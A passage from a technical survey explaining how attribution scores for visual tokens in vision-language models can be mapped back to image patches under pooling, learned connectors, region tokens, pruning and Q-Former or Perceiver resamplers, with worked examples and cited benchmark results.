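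This kind of pooling often produces overlapping windows. Yao and colleagues tested six further combinations of encoder, resolution and language model, and in five of them the grid shrank from 16 or 27 patches a side to 12, which makes the windows overlap. *SIEVE* (2026) describes a method that pools each image to a size set by a token budget and places each token at the centre of its cell.

### What coarser pooling costs

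Yao and colleagues also varied the amount of pooling, reducing LLaVA-1.5's 24 by 24 grid to 20, 16, 12 and 8 cells a side, and asked the models for bounding boxes. A box counted as correct if its intersection-over-union with the true box (the area the two share divided by the area they cover together) was at least 0.5. The researchers judged 12 by 12 the best balance between accuracy and token count.

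The window rule suggests one reason. At 20, 16 and 12 cells a side, every window is two patches wide, so each token averages four patches, and the extra tokens at 20 and 16 come from overlapping windows. The windows widen to three patches only at 8 cells a side. The ablation therefore varies both the number of tokens and the window size, and its results from 12 to 20 cells provide little evidence about the value of finer averaging.

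The comparison with no pooling is cleaner. With the same training, going from 576 tokens to 144 lowered box accuracy from 46.9 to 43.4 percent on RefCOCO and, on its variants, from 41.6 to 38.5 on RefCOCO+ and from 46.3 to 39.3 on RefCOCOg. The average over six tests of spatial understanding, such as where objects are relative to each other, barely changed, from 56.4 to 56.0. Pooling preserves coarse position well but makes precise boxes somewhat less accurate. Because the models wrote these boxes as text, the figures measure how much position information reaches the language model and are only indirect evidence about the quality of attribution maps.

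Yao and colleagues found that average pooling did better than max pooling on almost every measure, especially box accuracy. Average pooling is also easier to map back to pixels. Max pooling takes the largest value separately for each coordinate of the feature vector, so different patches supply different coordinates and the shares in W would change with every image.

### The resolution limit

If each token's score is divided equally among the patches in its block, the resulting map is constant over each block. Suppose an object fills exactly one patch of a 2 by 2 block. Any threshold selects all four patches or none of them. In the best case it selects only this block, and the intersection-over-union is 1/4. For a block of k by k patches, the limit is 1/k², which is 1/9 in Gemma 4 and 1/16 in Gemma 3. No threshold can reach the usual pass mark of 0.5 for an object this small, however good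 the attribution method is.

Larger objects have the same problem at their edges. An object of 2 by 2 patches can score 1 if it lines up with a block. If it is shifted by one patch in one direction, it straddles two blocks and can score at most 1/2. If it is shifted in both directions, it covers one patch in each of four blocks and can score at most 1/4. A square object ten patches wide, shifted in both directions, has a ceiling of 96/132, or 0.73, when the map includes the blocks along the sides but leaves out the four corners. Two attribution methods can therefore score differently on small objects just because their models merge patches differently, and comparisons across models should take the ceiling into account.

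Feeding the model a larger version of the image shrinks each token's footprint relative to the object. It can also change what the model attends to. In *Zoom Where the Answer Looks*, Hu, Xu and Hu (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-4B the correct answers to 300 questions and recorded the attention from the answer to the image. The image evidence for each question had been marked with boxes. A window drawn around the attention peak covered 54 percent of this evidence when the image had 98 tokens, 70 percent with 392 and 83 percent with 1,568, while the window grew only from 6 to 9 percent of the image.

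Hu and colleagues pooled all the maps to the same 98-token grid before measuring, so higher map resolution does not explain the gain. The share of attention on the evidence also stayed about the same, at 28 and 27 percent. Their explanation is that with few tokens the text is illegible, and the model attends to the right area but the wrong cells. A coarse map can therefore miss its target because its cells are too large or because the model attended to the wrong ones, and enlarging the map fixes neither problem.

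### Enlarging and smoothing the map

Copying each token's score into every pixel of its block leaves visible squares. Bilinear enlargement gives each pixel a weighted average of the four nearest token scores, with larger weights for nearer tokens. This removes the squares and makes the map look as if it had been measured at pixel level.

The interpolated map contains no new information, because the interpolation weights depend only on the grid. Two images with the same token scores get the same map, wherever their objects lie inside the blocks. The highest value is always at the centre of a token's footprint. If the object is in the corner patch of a block, the peak is off by 7 pixels both horizontally and vertically in Qwen2.5-VL, and by 21 pixels in Gemma 3.

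Thresholding a bilinear map can occasionally beat the limit of 1/4 when the tokens on the object's side of the block score nearly as high as the block itself and pull the outline towards the object. The smooth outline looks the same whether the encoder spread information about the object into those tokens or they scored high for some unrelated reason.

Filters change the scores themselves. *Attention Prompting on Image for Large Vision-Language Models* blurs the enlarged map with a mean filter to hide the rectangular pattern, then lays the map over the image as a hint for the model. The best filter size differed between two benchmarks, so no single setting can be assumed neutral. With a filter three tokens wide, an object covering one token surrounded by zeros keeps only 1/9 of its score at its centre, while an object covering 3 by 3 tokens with that same original score keeps all of it. The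 smaller object therefore looks nine times less important.

A median filter replaces each score with the middle value of its neighbourhood, which can delete small objects. In a 3 by 3 neighbourhood, the median is high only if at least five of the nine scores are high. An object covering 2 by 2 tokens contributes at most four high scores, so the filter removes it. In Qwen2.5-VL, such an object is 56 pixels wide in the resized image.

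Token maps are noisy, so there is a case for filtering them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, observed isolated bright specks of one to five tokens and designed a filter for them. It sorts the nine scores in a 3 by 3 neighbourhood and takes a weighted sum, with weights that are largest at the median and decrease on either side. On COCO photographs with Qwen2-VL-2B, the average intersection-over-union between thresholded maps and hand-drawn object masks was 22.4 percent without a filter, 26.0 percent with a median filter, 26.6 percent with a Gaussian blur and 27.4 percent with their own filter.

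The gain is real, but the measure gives higher scores to maps that look like the object. Li and colleagues say that they test plausibility, not whether the map reflects the model's reasoning. An average over all objects can also hide losses on the smallest ones. In Gemma 3's grid of 256 tokens, an object covering 0.4 percent of the image takes up about one token, the same size as a speck of noise, so a filter that uses only the scores cannot remove the noise and keep the object.

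## Tokens whose image area is learned or varies with the picture

With fixed blocks, a script can compute the token-to-patch matrix W from the grid size alone. Other connectors tie each token to a part of the image, but the extent of that part depends on training or on the image. The script must then derive W from the trained model's behaviour on that image, or from a list saved while the model runs.

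### Convolution around the pooling step

Cha, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Honeybee*, designed two connectors that keep more local detail than a plain resampler. One, C-Abstractor, passes the patch features through three convolution blocks, shrinks the grid by adaptive average pooling and applies three more convolution blocks. A convolution computes each position's new vector from that position and its neighbours, so a token also draws on patches outside its pooling window.

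The smaller Honeybee model has 16 by 16 patches and 12 by 12 tokens, and each pooling window is two patches wide. If every block contains one 3 by 3 convolution, as is usual, the blocks after pooling extend a token's reach to 7 by 7 cells of the pooled grid, and those before pooling add three patches on each side. Through these convolutions, a token near the centre can depend on 15 by 15 patches, almost the whole image, and a corner token on 9 by 9. The blocks also rescale each feature channel using its average over the whole grid, so every patch has some effect on every token.

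The nominal pooling windows still give a usable first W, since each block adds its result to its input, which probably keeps most of a token's content near its own cell. One can get a more accurate W by measuring how much token i changes when patch feature j changes slightly, then dividing each row by its sum. The nonlinear steps make these values depend on the image, so one has to repeat the measurement for each image. As with merged blocks, taking gradients at the connector's input takes less computation and avoids constructing W explicitly.

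vLLM, a library for running language models, includes a C-Abstractor for the model HyperCLOVAX-SEED Vision 3B. For video, the C-Abstractor pools each frame to one of two grid sizes. In an example from a code comment, some frames get 81 tokens and others get 9, so a token's nominal cell is either a ninth or a third of the frame's width. A mapping script therefore needs the token count of every frame.

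### Sampling points that move

D-Abstractor, the other Honeybee connector, has learned queries, but each query reads the patch grid at only a few points. It has a reference point p on the grid, K offsets from that point and K weights. In layer l, Cha and colleagues compute the query's next vector as

zˡ⁺¹ = Σₖ Aₖˡ X(p + Δoₖˡ),

where X(·) is the patch feature at a position, Δoₖ is an offset and Aₖ its weight. They start the reference points evenly spread over the image and start each query from the average of the features in its area. Without the even spread, the model's average benchmark score fell from 69.7 to 68.7.

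The sampling positions usually fall between patches, so bilinear interpolation mixes the four nearest features. If a query samples row 3.25, column 7.5 with a weight of 0.4, three quarters of that weight goes to row 3 and one quarter to row 4, and each share is split equally between columns 7 and 8. The two patches in row 3 therefore receive 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.15 each, and the two in row 4 receive 0.05 each. Adding up these shares over all K points gives the query's row of W for that layer. That row of W sums to 1 if the sampling weights sum to 1 and no point falls outside the grid.

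The offsets and weights are not in the model's configuration file. They come from the query's current vector, which already contains image features, so a script must record them during the forward pass. D-Abstractor has six layers. In the formula as written, the first five only affect where the sixth samples, but layers of this kind usually have residual connections that carry earlier samples into the output. It is therefore safer to record all six and weight each layer by how much it added to the final vector. Plotting only the reference points would show a regular grid, but the model may have sampled some distance away from them.

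### Queries confined to windows

A connector can also restrict which patch features each query can attend to. In *Improved Baselines for Data-efficient Perceptual Augmentation of LLMs*, Vallaeys, Shukor and colleagues (2024) tested a hard restriction. A small transformer with a single query processes each block of patch features, typically 2 by 2, separately. The query cannot attend to features outside its block, so the footprint is the same as with pooling.

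*MS-Resampler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a connector for LLaVA-1.5 in which the restriction is soft. The connector divides the 24 by 24 patch grid into as many regions as there are queries and anchors each query at the centre of its region. Three parallel resamplers process the image with windows 2, 6 and 24 patches wide around each anchor. Before the softmax, the connector subtracts a constant β from the attention logit of every patch outside the window. A small neural network merges the three outputs for each query into one token.

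The widest branch is meant to be global, since its window is as wide as the grid, but the published formula centres that window on the anchor, so it extends past the image's edge. With 144 queries, the window covers 13 by 13 patches for a corner query and 23 by 23 for a central one. The configuration is also uncertain, because the set-up lists windows of 2, 6 and 24, while the ablations label the full model 2, 6 and 14 and report the same scores.

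The exact width may matter little, because subtracting β only reduces the weight of a patch outside the window, multiplying it by e^−β, which is 0.37 if β is 1. The narrowest branch has 4 patches inside the window and 572 outside. If all of them match the query equally well, the share of the weight inside the window is 4 / (4 + 572 × 0.37), or about 2 percent. For half the weight to fall inside, β would have to be about 5. A query can learn to prefer patches near its anchor, but the window does not guarantee that it will.

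The benchmark results fit this reading. With a single branch, windows from 2 to 24 patches wide all gave between 99.6 and 100.0 percent of the uncompressed model's score. All three branches together gave 100.6 percent.

W for this connector therefore has to come from the attention weights on each image. Each branch e supplies its own matrix W⁽ᵉ⁾, and the row for token i is a mixture,

Wᵢ = c₁Wᵢ⁽¹⁾ + c₂Wᵢ⁽²⁾ + c₃Wᵢ⁽³⁾,

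where the three coefficients sum to 1 and express how much each branch contributed to the merged token. The merging network is nonlinear, so one has to estimate them, for example from its gradients. It does at least combine only outputs with the same token number, so the queries do not mix at this stage. Li, Li and colleagues also tried a plain average of the branches, which would give each a fixed coefficient of one third. It scored 99.5 percent, a small price for anyone who needs maps.

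### Regions that follow the picture

*RVLM* (Khosla, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lets the picture determine each token's image area but keeps an exact record of that area. The model first runs a segmentation algorithm from 2004 that joins neighbouring pixels of similar colour into connected regions. It then assigns each patch to the smallest region that covers at least a quarter of the patch, or to the region with the largest overlap if none does. It splits regions of more than 16 patches into connected groups. Cross-attention within each group produces one visual token.

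The list of groups supplies W:

Wᵢⱼ = 1/nᵢ if patch j is in group i, and 0 otherwise,

where nᵢ is the number of patches in the group. The segmentation depends only on the pixels, so the list exists before the model runs. One can replace the equal shares with the attention weights inside the group, though the outline stays the same.

When tokens cover different numbers of patches, the relative brightness of the patches depends on whether each token's score is divided among its patches or copied to all of them. Suppose a token for 16 patches of sky has a score of 0.32 and a token for a single patch with a road sign has 0.04. Dividing gives each sky patch 0.02 and the sign 0.04, so the sign is twice as bright. Copying makes each sky patch eight times as bright as the sign. The divided map shows importance per unit of area and preserves the total score, while the copied map shows the importance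 of whole tokens. Either is defensible, but the caption should specify which one is shown.

Khosla and colleagues compared the model with an otherwise identical one that uses fixed pooling:

| Task | Score, fixed pooling | Score, regions | Tokens per image, fixed pooling | Tokens per image, regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about images | 85.2 | 84.4 | 793 | 700 |
| Pointing | 66.7 | 67.1 | 1,793 | 1,065 |
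| Counting | 90.2 | 91.1 | 1,655 | 990 |
| Segmentation | 69.9 | 71.2 | 1,390 | 950 |
| Depth | 83.5 | 85.4 | 1,617 | 916 |

Across all 35 tests, regions needed 21.5 percent fewer tokens. On the largest images, those over two megapixels, they needed 51.8 percent fewer and raised the average score from 68.4 to 73.7. They did worse on small text, and the score on questions about infographics fell from 79.2 to 74.3, because thin lettering can end up in the same region as its background. The same cases will be hard to map. When each patch gets an equal share, an object that fills one patch of a 16-patch group can have an overlap of at most 1/16, as in Gemma 3.

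How patches are assigned to tokens affects the model's pointing accuracy as well as attribution maps. To point at something, the model picks a region, then a patch in that region, then a spot in the patch. In an early version, some patches belonged to no region or to several, and some regions had more patches than the patch-selection step could handle. That version scored 10.0 on a pointing test, compared with 84.4 for fixed pooling. Assigning every patch to exactly one region and capping the number of patches per region raised the score to 86.6.

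Other ways of forming regions produce worse matrices. SAM, a widely used segmentation model, left 13 to 29 percent of pixels uncovered on the test sets. A patch that belongs to no region has a column of zeros in W, so it stays dark regardless of the scores. When Khosla and colleagues derived the regions from the model's own features, the regions split into pieces during training. After 1,000 steps, about 37 percent of the region tokens in text-heavy images covered two or more separate areas. A script can still draw such a token, but it can divide the score between the areas only by convention.

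### Pruned and merged tokens

Many systems shorten the sequence after the encoder has produced a regular grid. Pruning discards some tokens, while merging combines similar ones. Bolya, Feichtenhofer and Fu (2023) introduced *Token Merging* (ToMe), which needs no extra training and can merge tokens in every layer of a vision transformer. *MaMe Matrix Based Token Merging* (2026) gives the usual argument for merging, that pruning loses information irreversibly.

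*Grounding-Aware Token Pruning* (2025) writes the shortened sequence as V[I], where V is the full list of visual tokens and I holds the indices of those with the highest selection scores. Building W requires only I, and without I the attribution scores of the kept tokens cannot be matched to positions in the image. If I begins with 3, the first row of W has a 1 in column 3 and zeros elsewhere.

Take a grid of 4 by 4 patches, numbered from 0 to 15 row by row. A pruning method keeps patches 3, 6, 9, 10 and 13, and an attribution method gives them scores of 0.05, 0.15, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.10. Placed by their indices, with a dash for each discarded patch, the scores form this map:

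| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | – | – | – | 0.05 |
| Row 1 | – | – | 0.15 | – |
| Row 2 | – | 0.20 | 0.50 | – |
| Row 3 | – | 0.10 | – | – |

A script that ignores the indices fills the grid from the top left and pads it with zeros:

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Row 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
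| Row 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The peak has moved from the middle of the image to the top right corner. Both maps sum to 1, so checking the total does not reveal the mistake. Five scores cannot fill a square grid, which might alert someone, but keeping a quarter of LLaVA-1.5's 576 tokens leaves 144, which reshape into a meaningless 12 by 12 grid. The saved list I must also match the order in which the tokens enter the language model. Some code returns indices ranked by selection score, which may be a different order.

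The language model also needs the positions. *Grounding-Aware Token Pruning* reports that giving the tokens kept after pruning the wrong position numbers hardly affected answers on GQA, a benchmark of questions about images, but made object localisation on RefCOCO much worse. This agrees with the shuffling experiment by Schaumlöffel and colleagues, in which LLaVA-1.5 could still name objects but not locate them. Good answers therefore don't prove that a pruning pipeline handles positions correctly.

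For merging, the software must instead save a list of which patches went into each token. MMagic, a toolbox for image generation, documents a function that builds the merge and unmerge operations together, which would be sensible in attribution code too. When merging happens in several layers, W is again a product of matrices, but the shares depend on how the software averages. If it merges patches A and B and then merges the result with C, a plain average gives A and B a quarter each and C half, while an average weighted by group size gives each patch a third. ToMe matches tokens by similarity, so merged patches may also lie far apart. For example, one score may belong to two patches of sky on opposite sides of a tower.

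Khosla and colleagues tested pruning, merging and a hybrid of the two at the same token counts as their regions. All three largely kept their scores on questions about images but scored much lower on pointing, segmentation and depth.

### What a blank cell means

In the example, a zero means that the attribution method found no importance at a token that reached the language model, while a dash means that the software removed the token, so the method had nothing to measure. Most colour maps draw both in the same dark blue, and a reader will take both to mean that the patch was irrelevant to the answer.

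When a token is removed also matters. *HERO* (Li, Liang et al., 2025) discards tokens before the language model receives them, while the earlier methods FastV and SparseVLM discard them inside the model, based on attention from the text. A token that FastV removes after the second layer has had two layers to pass information to the question's tokens. Even a token that never reaches the language model may have influenced the answer, because the encoder had already mixed its content into its neighbours.

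HERO prunes image tokens in LLaVA-NeXT, which encodes up to four tiles and a thumbnail, each with 576 tokens. With four tiles and a budget of 20 percent, it keeps 115 tokens from the thumbnail and divides about 461 among the tiles, giving more to a tile if its overall content resembles the thumbnail's or matches the wording of the question. Two questions about the same photograph can therefore leave different patches blank, and a difference between their attribution maps may come from the pruning alone.

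Within each view, HERO ranks tokens by the attention they receive from the encoder's class token. For tiles it uses layers 6 to 10, where this attention falls on the main objects. For the thumbnail it uses layer 22, where the attention has collapsed onto a few background patches that carry information about the whole scene. Li, Liang and colleagues tested this distinction in LLaVA-1.5-7B by keeping only a tenth of the tokens. Captions scored 3.6 out of 5 for naming objects correctly when the tokens kept were those with the most attention in middle layers, and 1.9 when they were those with the most attention in later layers. The later-layer captions did better on the overall scene. A bright background cell in HERO's thumbnail therefore probably reflects the whole scene, for the same reason that a bright register token does.

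Pruning can leave a model's answers nearly as good. At 40 percent of the tokens, HERO matched or beat the full 7B model on six of ten benchmarks, although its score on questions about charts fell from 54.8 to 48.5. Even when the score holds up, the patches left blank in the map may have been informative, since the full model may have relied on them while the pruned model found the answer elsewhere. The practical remedy is to draw removed patches in a separate colour or hatching. To test whether a removed patch was important, one can restore its token at its original position, run the model again and compare the answers.

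## Why the outputs of a Q-Former or Perceiver resampler have no fixed place

Software can map a pruned or merged token back to its place in the image if it has saved which patches the token came from. It has no such record to save for a query token, because the connector never assigns patches to query tokens, and each one can take information from the whole image.

### Inside the Q-Former

*BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Q-Former to link a vision encoder to a language model while the weights of both stay fixed. The Q-Former has 32 learned queries, each a vector of 768 numbers, and it starts from the same 32 vectors for every image. An image of 224 × 224 pixels reaches it as 257 feature vectors, one for each patch in a 16 × 16 grid and one for the class token.

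The Q-Former processes its 32 queries in 12 blocks, matching BERT-base, the text model that supplies its starting weights. In each block, the queries first exchange information by self-attention. In every other block, six in total, each query then gathers image features by cross-attention. Every block ends with a small feed-forward network that transforms each query separately. After the last block, a linear layer converts the 32 resulting vectors to the language model's width, and they enter its input sequence ahead of the text.

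Only the first cross-attention step uses query vectors that are the same for every image. After that step, each query contains image content, which changes which patches it attends to in the next one. Self-attention also moves content between queries. Suppose query 5 has gathered features of a dog and query 20 features of the sky. If query 5 then takes 40 percent of its self-attention average from query 20, it contains information about the sky even though it never gave any weight to a sky patch.

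Li and colleagues first trained the Q-Former on images and captions with three objectives. The contrastive objective, which makes an image similar to its own caption, compares the caption with each of the 32 outputs and keeps only the highest similarity. In the matching objective, a classifier judges from each output whether a caption fits the image, and the final score is the unweighted average of the 32 results. The third objective is to generate the caption from what the queries extracted. None of the three uses the location of anything in the image or treats any query differently because of its number.

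### The Perceiver resampler

*Flamingo* (2022) describes a resampler with 64 learned queries. The encoder outputs a two-dimensional grid of features, which the software flattens into a list before the resampler receives it. *Adding Multimodal Capabilities to a Text-only Translation Model* (2024) uses the same kind of resampler and writes out one layer. With w for the image features and λ for the queries, the layer computes

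λ′ = λ + MHA(Q = λ, K = [w, λ], V = [w, λ]), then λ′ + FF(λ′).

MHA is multi-head attention, FF is a feed-forward network, and [w, λ] is w and λ joined into one list. The result becomes λ in the next layer.

The Perceiver resampler uses a single attention step where the Q-Former uses separate self-attention and cross-attention. Each query's weights sum to 1 over the image features and the queries together. If a query matches 576 patches and 64 queries equally well, the patches receive 576/640, or 90 percent, of its weight, and the queries receive the rest. A row of W that contains only the patch weights therefore sums to less than 1.

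Flamingo's language model reads the 64 outputs through extra cross-attention layers instead of receiving them in its input sequence. Cross-attention has no built-in order, so shuffling the outputs would leave the answer unchanged unless something else marks their positions. In LLaVA-1.5, by contrast, shuffling the visual tokens destroyed the model's ability to locate objects.

### Query token 5 has no address

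In LLaVA-1.5, token 5 stands for the patch in row 1, column 5. In a resampler, the number 5 has no such meaning, as the attention formula shows. A query q gathers

z = Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ, where αⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(q·kₘ/√d).

Reordering the patches only reorders the terms of the sum, so z stays the same. A patch's position can affect z only if the encoder has recorded it in the patch's key or value.

The order of the queries is just as arbitrary. All queries pass through the same weights and differ only in their starting vectors, so swapping the starting vectors of queries 5 and 20 swaps outputs 5 and 20 and changes nothing else. The highest similarity and the average used in BLIP-2's first training stage stay the same, so this stage favors none of the 32! (about 2.6 × 10³⁵) possible orders. A language model that reads the tokens in sequence does respond to their order, so token 5 may acquire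 a particular function, but nothing ties that function to an area of the image.

By design, then, the footprint of every query token is the whole image. If one fills in W by footprint, every entry is 1/M, and the patch map is

pⱼ = (1/M) Σᵢ aᵢ

for every patch j. The map is one flat colour whatever the scores are.

Researchers still sometimes draw query tokens as a square. Yao and colleagues trained a Q-Former with 64 queries and laid its tokens out in an 8 by 8 grid. For a photograph of remote controls, they found that tokens (0, 1) and (2, 0) were nearly identical and that both attended to the bottom-right panel of the right-hand remote. The grid is fine as a compact way to print 64 tokens, and a 4 by 16 layout would be equally correct. But both tokens are near the grid's top left corner, so stretching the grid over the photograph would place the evidence on the wrong side of the picture.

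The area a query token draws on can also change from image to image. Suppose an image has three patches, with a dog on the left, grass in the middle and sky on the right. A query's logit is 3 for the dog and 0 for each of the other two. After the softmax, the dog receives a weight of 0.91 and the others about 0.045 each. If the dog and the sky swap places, the weight of 0.91 moves from the left patch to the right one, even though the query is the same.

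Training can give a query a preference for a location, because the patch features usually contain some information about position. Suppose the same query adds 2 to the logit of whatever is on the right. With the dog on the left, the weights are 0.71 for the dog, 0.04 for the grass and 0.26 for the sky. With the dog on the right, the dog receives 0.99. Averaged over many images, this query's attention would lean to the right, but that average wouldn't reliably show where its content came from in a single image. When the dog is on the left, most of the content still comes from the left.

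### When the question changes the tokens

In BLIP-2, the visual tokens for an image are the same whatever the user asks. *InstructBLIP* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023) changed this by feeding the instruction into the Q-Former as well as the language model. The queries attend to the instruction's tokens through self-attention, so they contain information about the question when they gather image features.

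W then depends on the question as well as the image. If two questions about one photograph give different maps, the language model may have used the same tokens differently, or the Q-Former may have built different tokens. Dividing a map by the map for a generic prompt does not separate these two causes, because the generic prompt produces its own tokens and its own W. Some of a query token's content may also come from the words of the question, in which case part of its score belongs to no pixel.

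Removing the instruction from the Q-Former lowered the scores on all the datasets Dai and colleagues tested:

| Dataset | FlanT5-XL, with instruction | FlanT5-XL, without | Vicuna-7B, with instruction | Vicuna-7B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 48.4 | 45.9 | 49.2 | 48.2 |
| ScienceQA (questions with images) | 70.4 | 63.4 | 60.5 | 55.2 |
| IconQA | 50.0 | 45.8 | 43.1 | 41.2 |
| VizWiz | 32.7 | 25.1 | 34.5 | 32.4 |
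| iVQA (video) | 53.1 | 47.5 | 52.2 | 36.8 |

InstructBLIP used two language models, FlanT5-XL and Vicuna-7B. It reports that the drop is larger on tasks that need spatial or temporal reasoning, and suggests that the instruction guides the queries to informative regions. The figures only partly support this. With FlanT5-XL, the drop was largest on VizWiz, a set of everyday questions from blind people about their own photographs, and smallest on GQA, which has many questions about spatial relations. The results do show that the instruction changes the tokens enough to affect performance, so anyone mapping InstructBLIP has to recompute W for every question.

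### Storing a location is different from having one

Query tokens can together specify the position of every object in an image, even if each token draws on the whole image. Similarly, the sentence "the cat is in the top left corner" gives the cat's position, although none of its words is located in that corner.

*Lost in Space* (Pantazopoulos, Suglia and colleagues, 2024) used probes to test how much location information the tokens contain. Probes are small classifiers trained to predict a particular fact from a model's internal vectors. The paper's basic probe is a single linear layer that receives all the query tokens at once. It was tested on the Q-Former from BLIP-2's first training stage and the one from InstructBLIP, and each Q-Former received the task's text along with the image.

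The hardest of their three tasks was RefCOCOg, where the probe predicts the box around the object that a phrase describes. In VSR, the probe decides whether a caption about the spatial relation between two things is true. They built the third and easiest task by dividing each image into a 3 by 3 grid. A caption names an object and a cell, such as "top left", and the probe decides whether the object is in that cell.

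They ran each test twice. In one version, the Q-Former stayed frozen, so the probe could use only what the tokens already contained. In the other, the Q-Former and the probe were trained together on the task.

| Test accuracy (%) | RefCOCOg | VSR | 3 by 3 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 Q-Former, frozen | 30.3 | 65.0 | 69.5 |
| BLIP-2 Q-Former, trained with the probe | 71.7 | 80.5 | 81.4 |
| InstructBLIP Q-Former, frozen | 19.9 | 55.7 | 63.1 |
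| InstructBLIP Q-Former, trained with the probe | 69.3 | 77.0 | 80.9 |
| ViLT, a model of similar size that keeps its patches | 68.9 | 71.5 | 83.3 |
| Random guessing | – | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| People | – | 95.4 | 92.3 |

The frozen tokens contain some location information, but a linear probe recovers little of it. Predicting box coordinates might be too hard for one linear layer, so the two yes-or-no tasks are a useful check. The frozen Q-Formers also did poorly on those tasks. On captions about direction, the frozen BLIP-2 Q-Former scored 42.1 percent, which is below chance, and training raised this to 75.0 percent.

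More powerful probes helped only a little. When the probe had four layers instead of one, accuracy for the BLIP-2 Q-Former rose to 34.5 percent on RefCOCOg, stayed at 65.0 on VSR and reached 70.7 on the grid task. InstructBLIP's Q-Former gained more on RefCOCOg, also reaching 34.5, but Pantazopoulos and colleagues argue that such a probe may itself be building up the spatial understanding. They also probed the intermediate layers and found no sign that the Q-Former picks up locations early and then discards them. Accuracy was higher in BLIP-2's deeper layers and fluctuated within a narrow range across InstructBLIP's layers.

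The 30.3 percent may overstate how much location information the Q-Former's outputs contain. Among broad categories of object, the frozen probe did best on those whose boxes were large and near the centre. Pantazopoulos and colleagues conclude that the Q-Former summarises the most central things in an image. But a probe that had only learned to guess a large box in the middle would produce the same pattern, and they give no score for such a guess.

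They tested only connectors that combine image and text, which excludes Flamingo's resampler and the one in the original Qwen-VL. They also did not control for model size or training data, so they leave open whether spatial understanding emerges at larger scale. Their use of BLIP-2's first-stage Q-Former also limits the results, because the version that feeds the language model has gone through a second stage of training.

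The jump to 71.7 percent shows that 32 vectors can hold location information and that the standard training does not store it in an easily readable form. It does not show that each token has a fixed place in the image, because the trained Q-Former has the same architecture as the frozen one, each query can still attend to every patch, and the probe reads all 32 tokens together. The low score does not show where individual tokens get their content either. A token could take all its content from one patch without recording which patch it was. The probe would then fail, even though a map of that token's attention could be perfectly accurate.

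### Queries that specialise and repeat

Yao and colleagues used gradient-weighted attention maps to trace relevance from the generated words to the 64 query tokens of their Q-Former, and from those tokens to the image patches. In a photograph of zebras on grassland, different tokens responded to the three animals, parts of their bodies, the texture of their coats and the distant background. The queries specialised by object or attribute, so the area each one covered depended on where its object was in the image.

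Many of the tokens also repeated one another, like the two that covered the same panel of the remote control. Yao and colleagues argue that this repetition wastes capacity and loses detail. The photo's caption mentions purple and red buttons, but the query tokens drew on patches that didn't include them, and the final map highlighted the wrong area. When they pooled the same features into 64 tokens, one token retained the buttons and the map highlighted them.

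These are a few hand-picked pictures, analysed with a relevance method the researchers designed themselves. Their Q-Former was also much smaller than BLIP-2's, with one self-attention layer and one cross-attention layer, and they do not count how often repetition occurs. Repetition is still plausible, because BLIP-2's matching objective averages 32 separate predictions about the same caption. Training can therefore push every query to gather similar evidence, and no objective pushes the queries apart.

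Even when W is correct, two tokens can have the same row w. If tokens 1 and 2 do, they contribute a₁w + a₂w = (a₁ + a₂)w to the attribution map, so their two scores provide only one pattern. Such repetition can make the rank of W much lower than the number of tokens, and the map then has even less detail than the token count suggests.

Rankings of single tokens also become misleading when several tokens encode the same object. Suppose three tokens encode the remote and score 0.1 each, while one token encodes the table and scores 0.2. The table's token ranks first, although the remote's tokens total 0.3. Deleting one of the remote's tokens may not change the answer, because the other two contain the same information. A fair deletion test has to remove tokens with similar content together.

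### Comparisons at equal token counts

A resampler usually produces fewer tokens than an MLP, so comparing them directly mixes the effect of the connector's design with the effect of token count. Yao and colleagues compared four connectors at 144 tokens each. They used LLaVA-1.5's encoder and training data with a 7B language model, which they tuned with LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights.

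| Connector | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | RefCOCOg | VQAv2 | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-Former | 15.1 | 10.5 | 11.6 | 65.6 | 51.2 |
| D-Abstractor | 32.9 | 27.6 | 32.4 | 71.1 | 49.7 |
| C-Abstractor | 40.6 | 34.3 | 38.4 | 70.9 | 47.8 |
| Average pooling | 43.4 | 38.5 | 39.3 | 74.0 | 49.7 |

The first three columns give the percentage of correct boxes, and the last two give scores for answering questions about images. Connectors that tie each token more firmly to a place got more boxes right. The D-Abstractor, whose learned queries start from evenly spread reference points, scored between the Q-Former and the two connectors that use a grid. The question-answering scores differ much less, and the Q-Former scored highest on VizWiz.

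In *Spatial-Aware Efficient Projector for MLLMs via Multi-Layer Feature Aggregation*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison with the LLaVA-1.5 training recipe, also at 144 tokens. Averaged over eight test sets from the RefCOCO family, the resampler found 26.3 percent of the boxes and the C-Abstractor 55.2 percent. An MLP with all 576 tokens found 51.7 percent. Cutting the tokens to a quarter therefore did not harm localisation when the connector kept the grid. Both teams were promoting their own connectors, but both found that the resampler localised poorly.

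Cha and colleagues tried to fix this by adding positional embeddings, vectors that mark each patch's location, to the features the resampler receives. With 144 tokens, the average score over three general benchmarks rose from 64.2 to 64.4. One score rose by a point and the other two fell slightly. They did not report the effect on spatial tasks separately, so a small benefit there is possible.

Adding positional embeddings probably helped little because the resampler's input already contained position information. A linear connector, which passes on the same encoder features without extra embeddings, averaged 52.6 on six spatial tasks with 256 tokens, compared with 45.6 for the resampler. Positional embeddings indicate where each patch is, but they do not tie a query to a fixed location or ensure that its output retains the patch locations.

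Even with 400 tokens, a resampler averaged 68.1 on the general benchmarks, less than the C-Abstractor's 69.5 with 64 tokens. In an example from Cha and colleagues, a picture of a man at a meal, the resampler's attention was concentrated on a few regions such as the man, with little on the food, the cups and the people behind him.

Poor bounding-box scores are a reason to distrust such a model's statements about location, but, as with pooling, they are only indirect evidence about its attribution maps. A researcher with access to the connector can still inspect which patches the tokens came from, even though the language model does not receive that information.

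### Does the gap close with more training?

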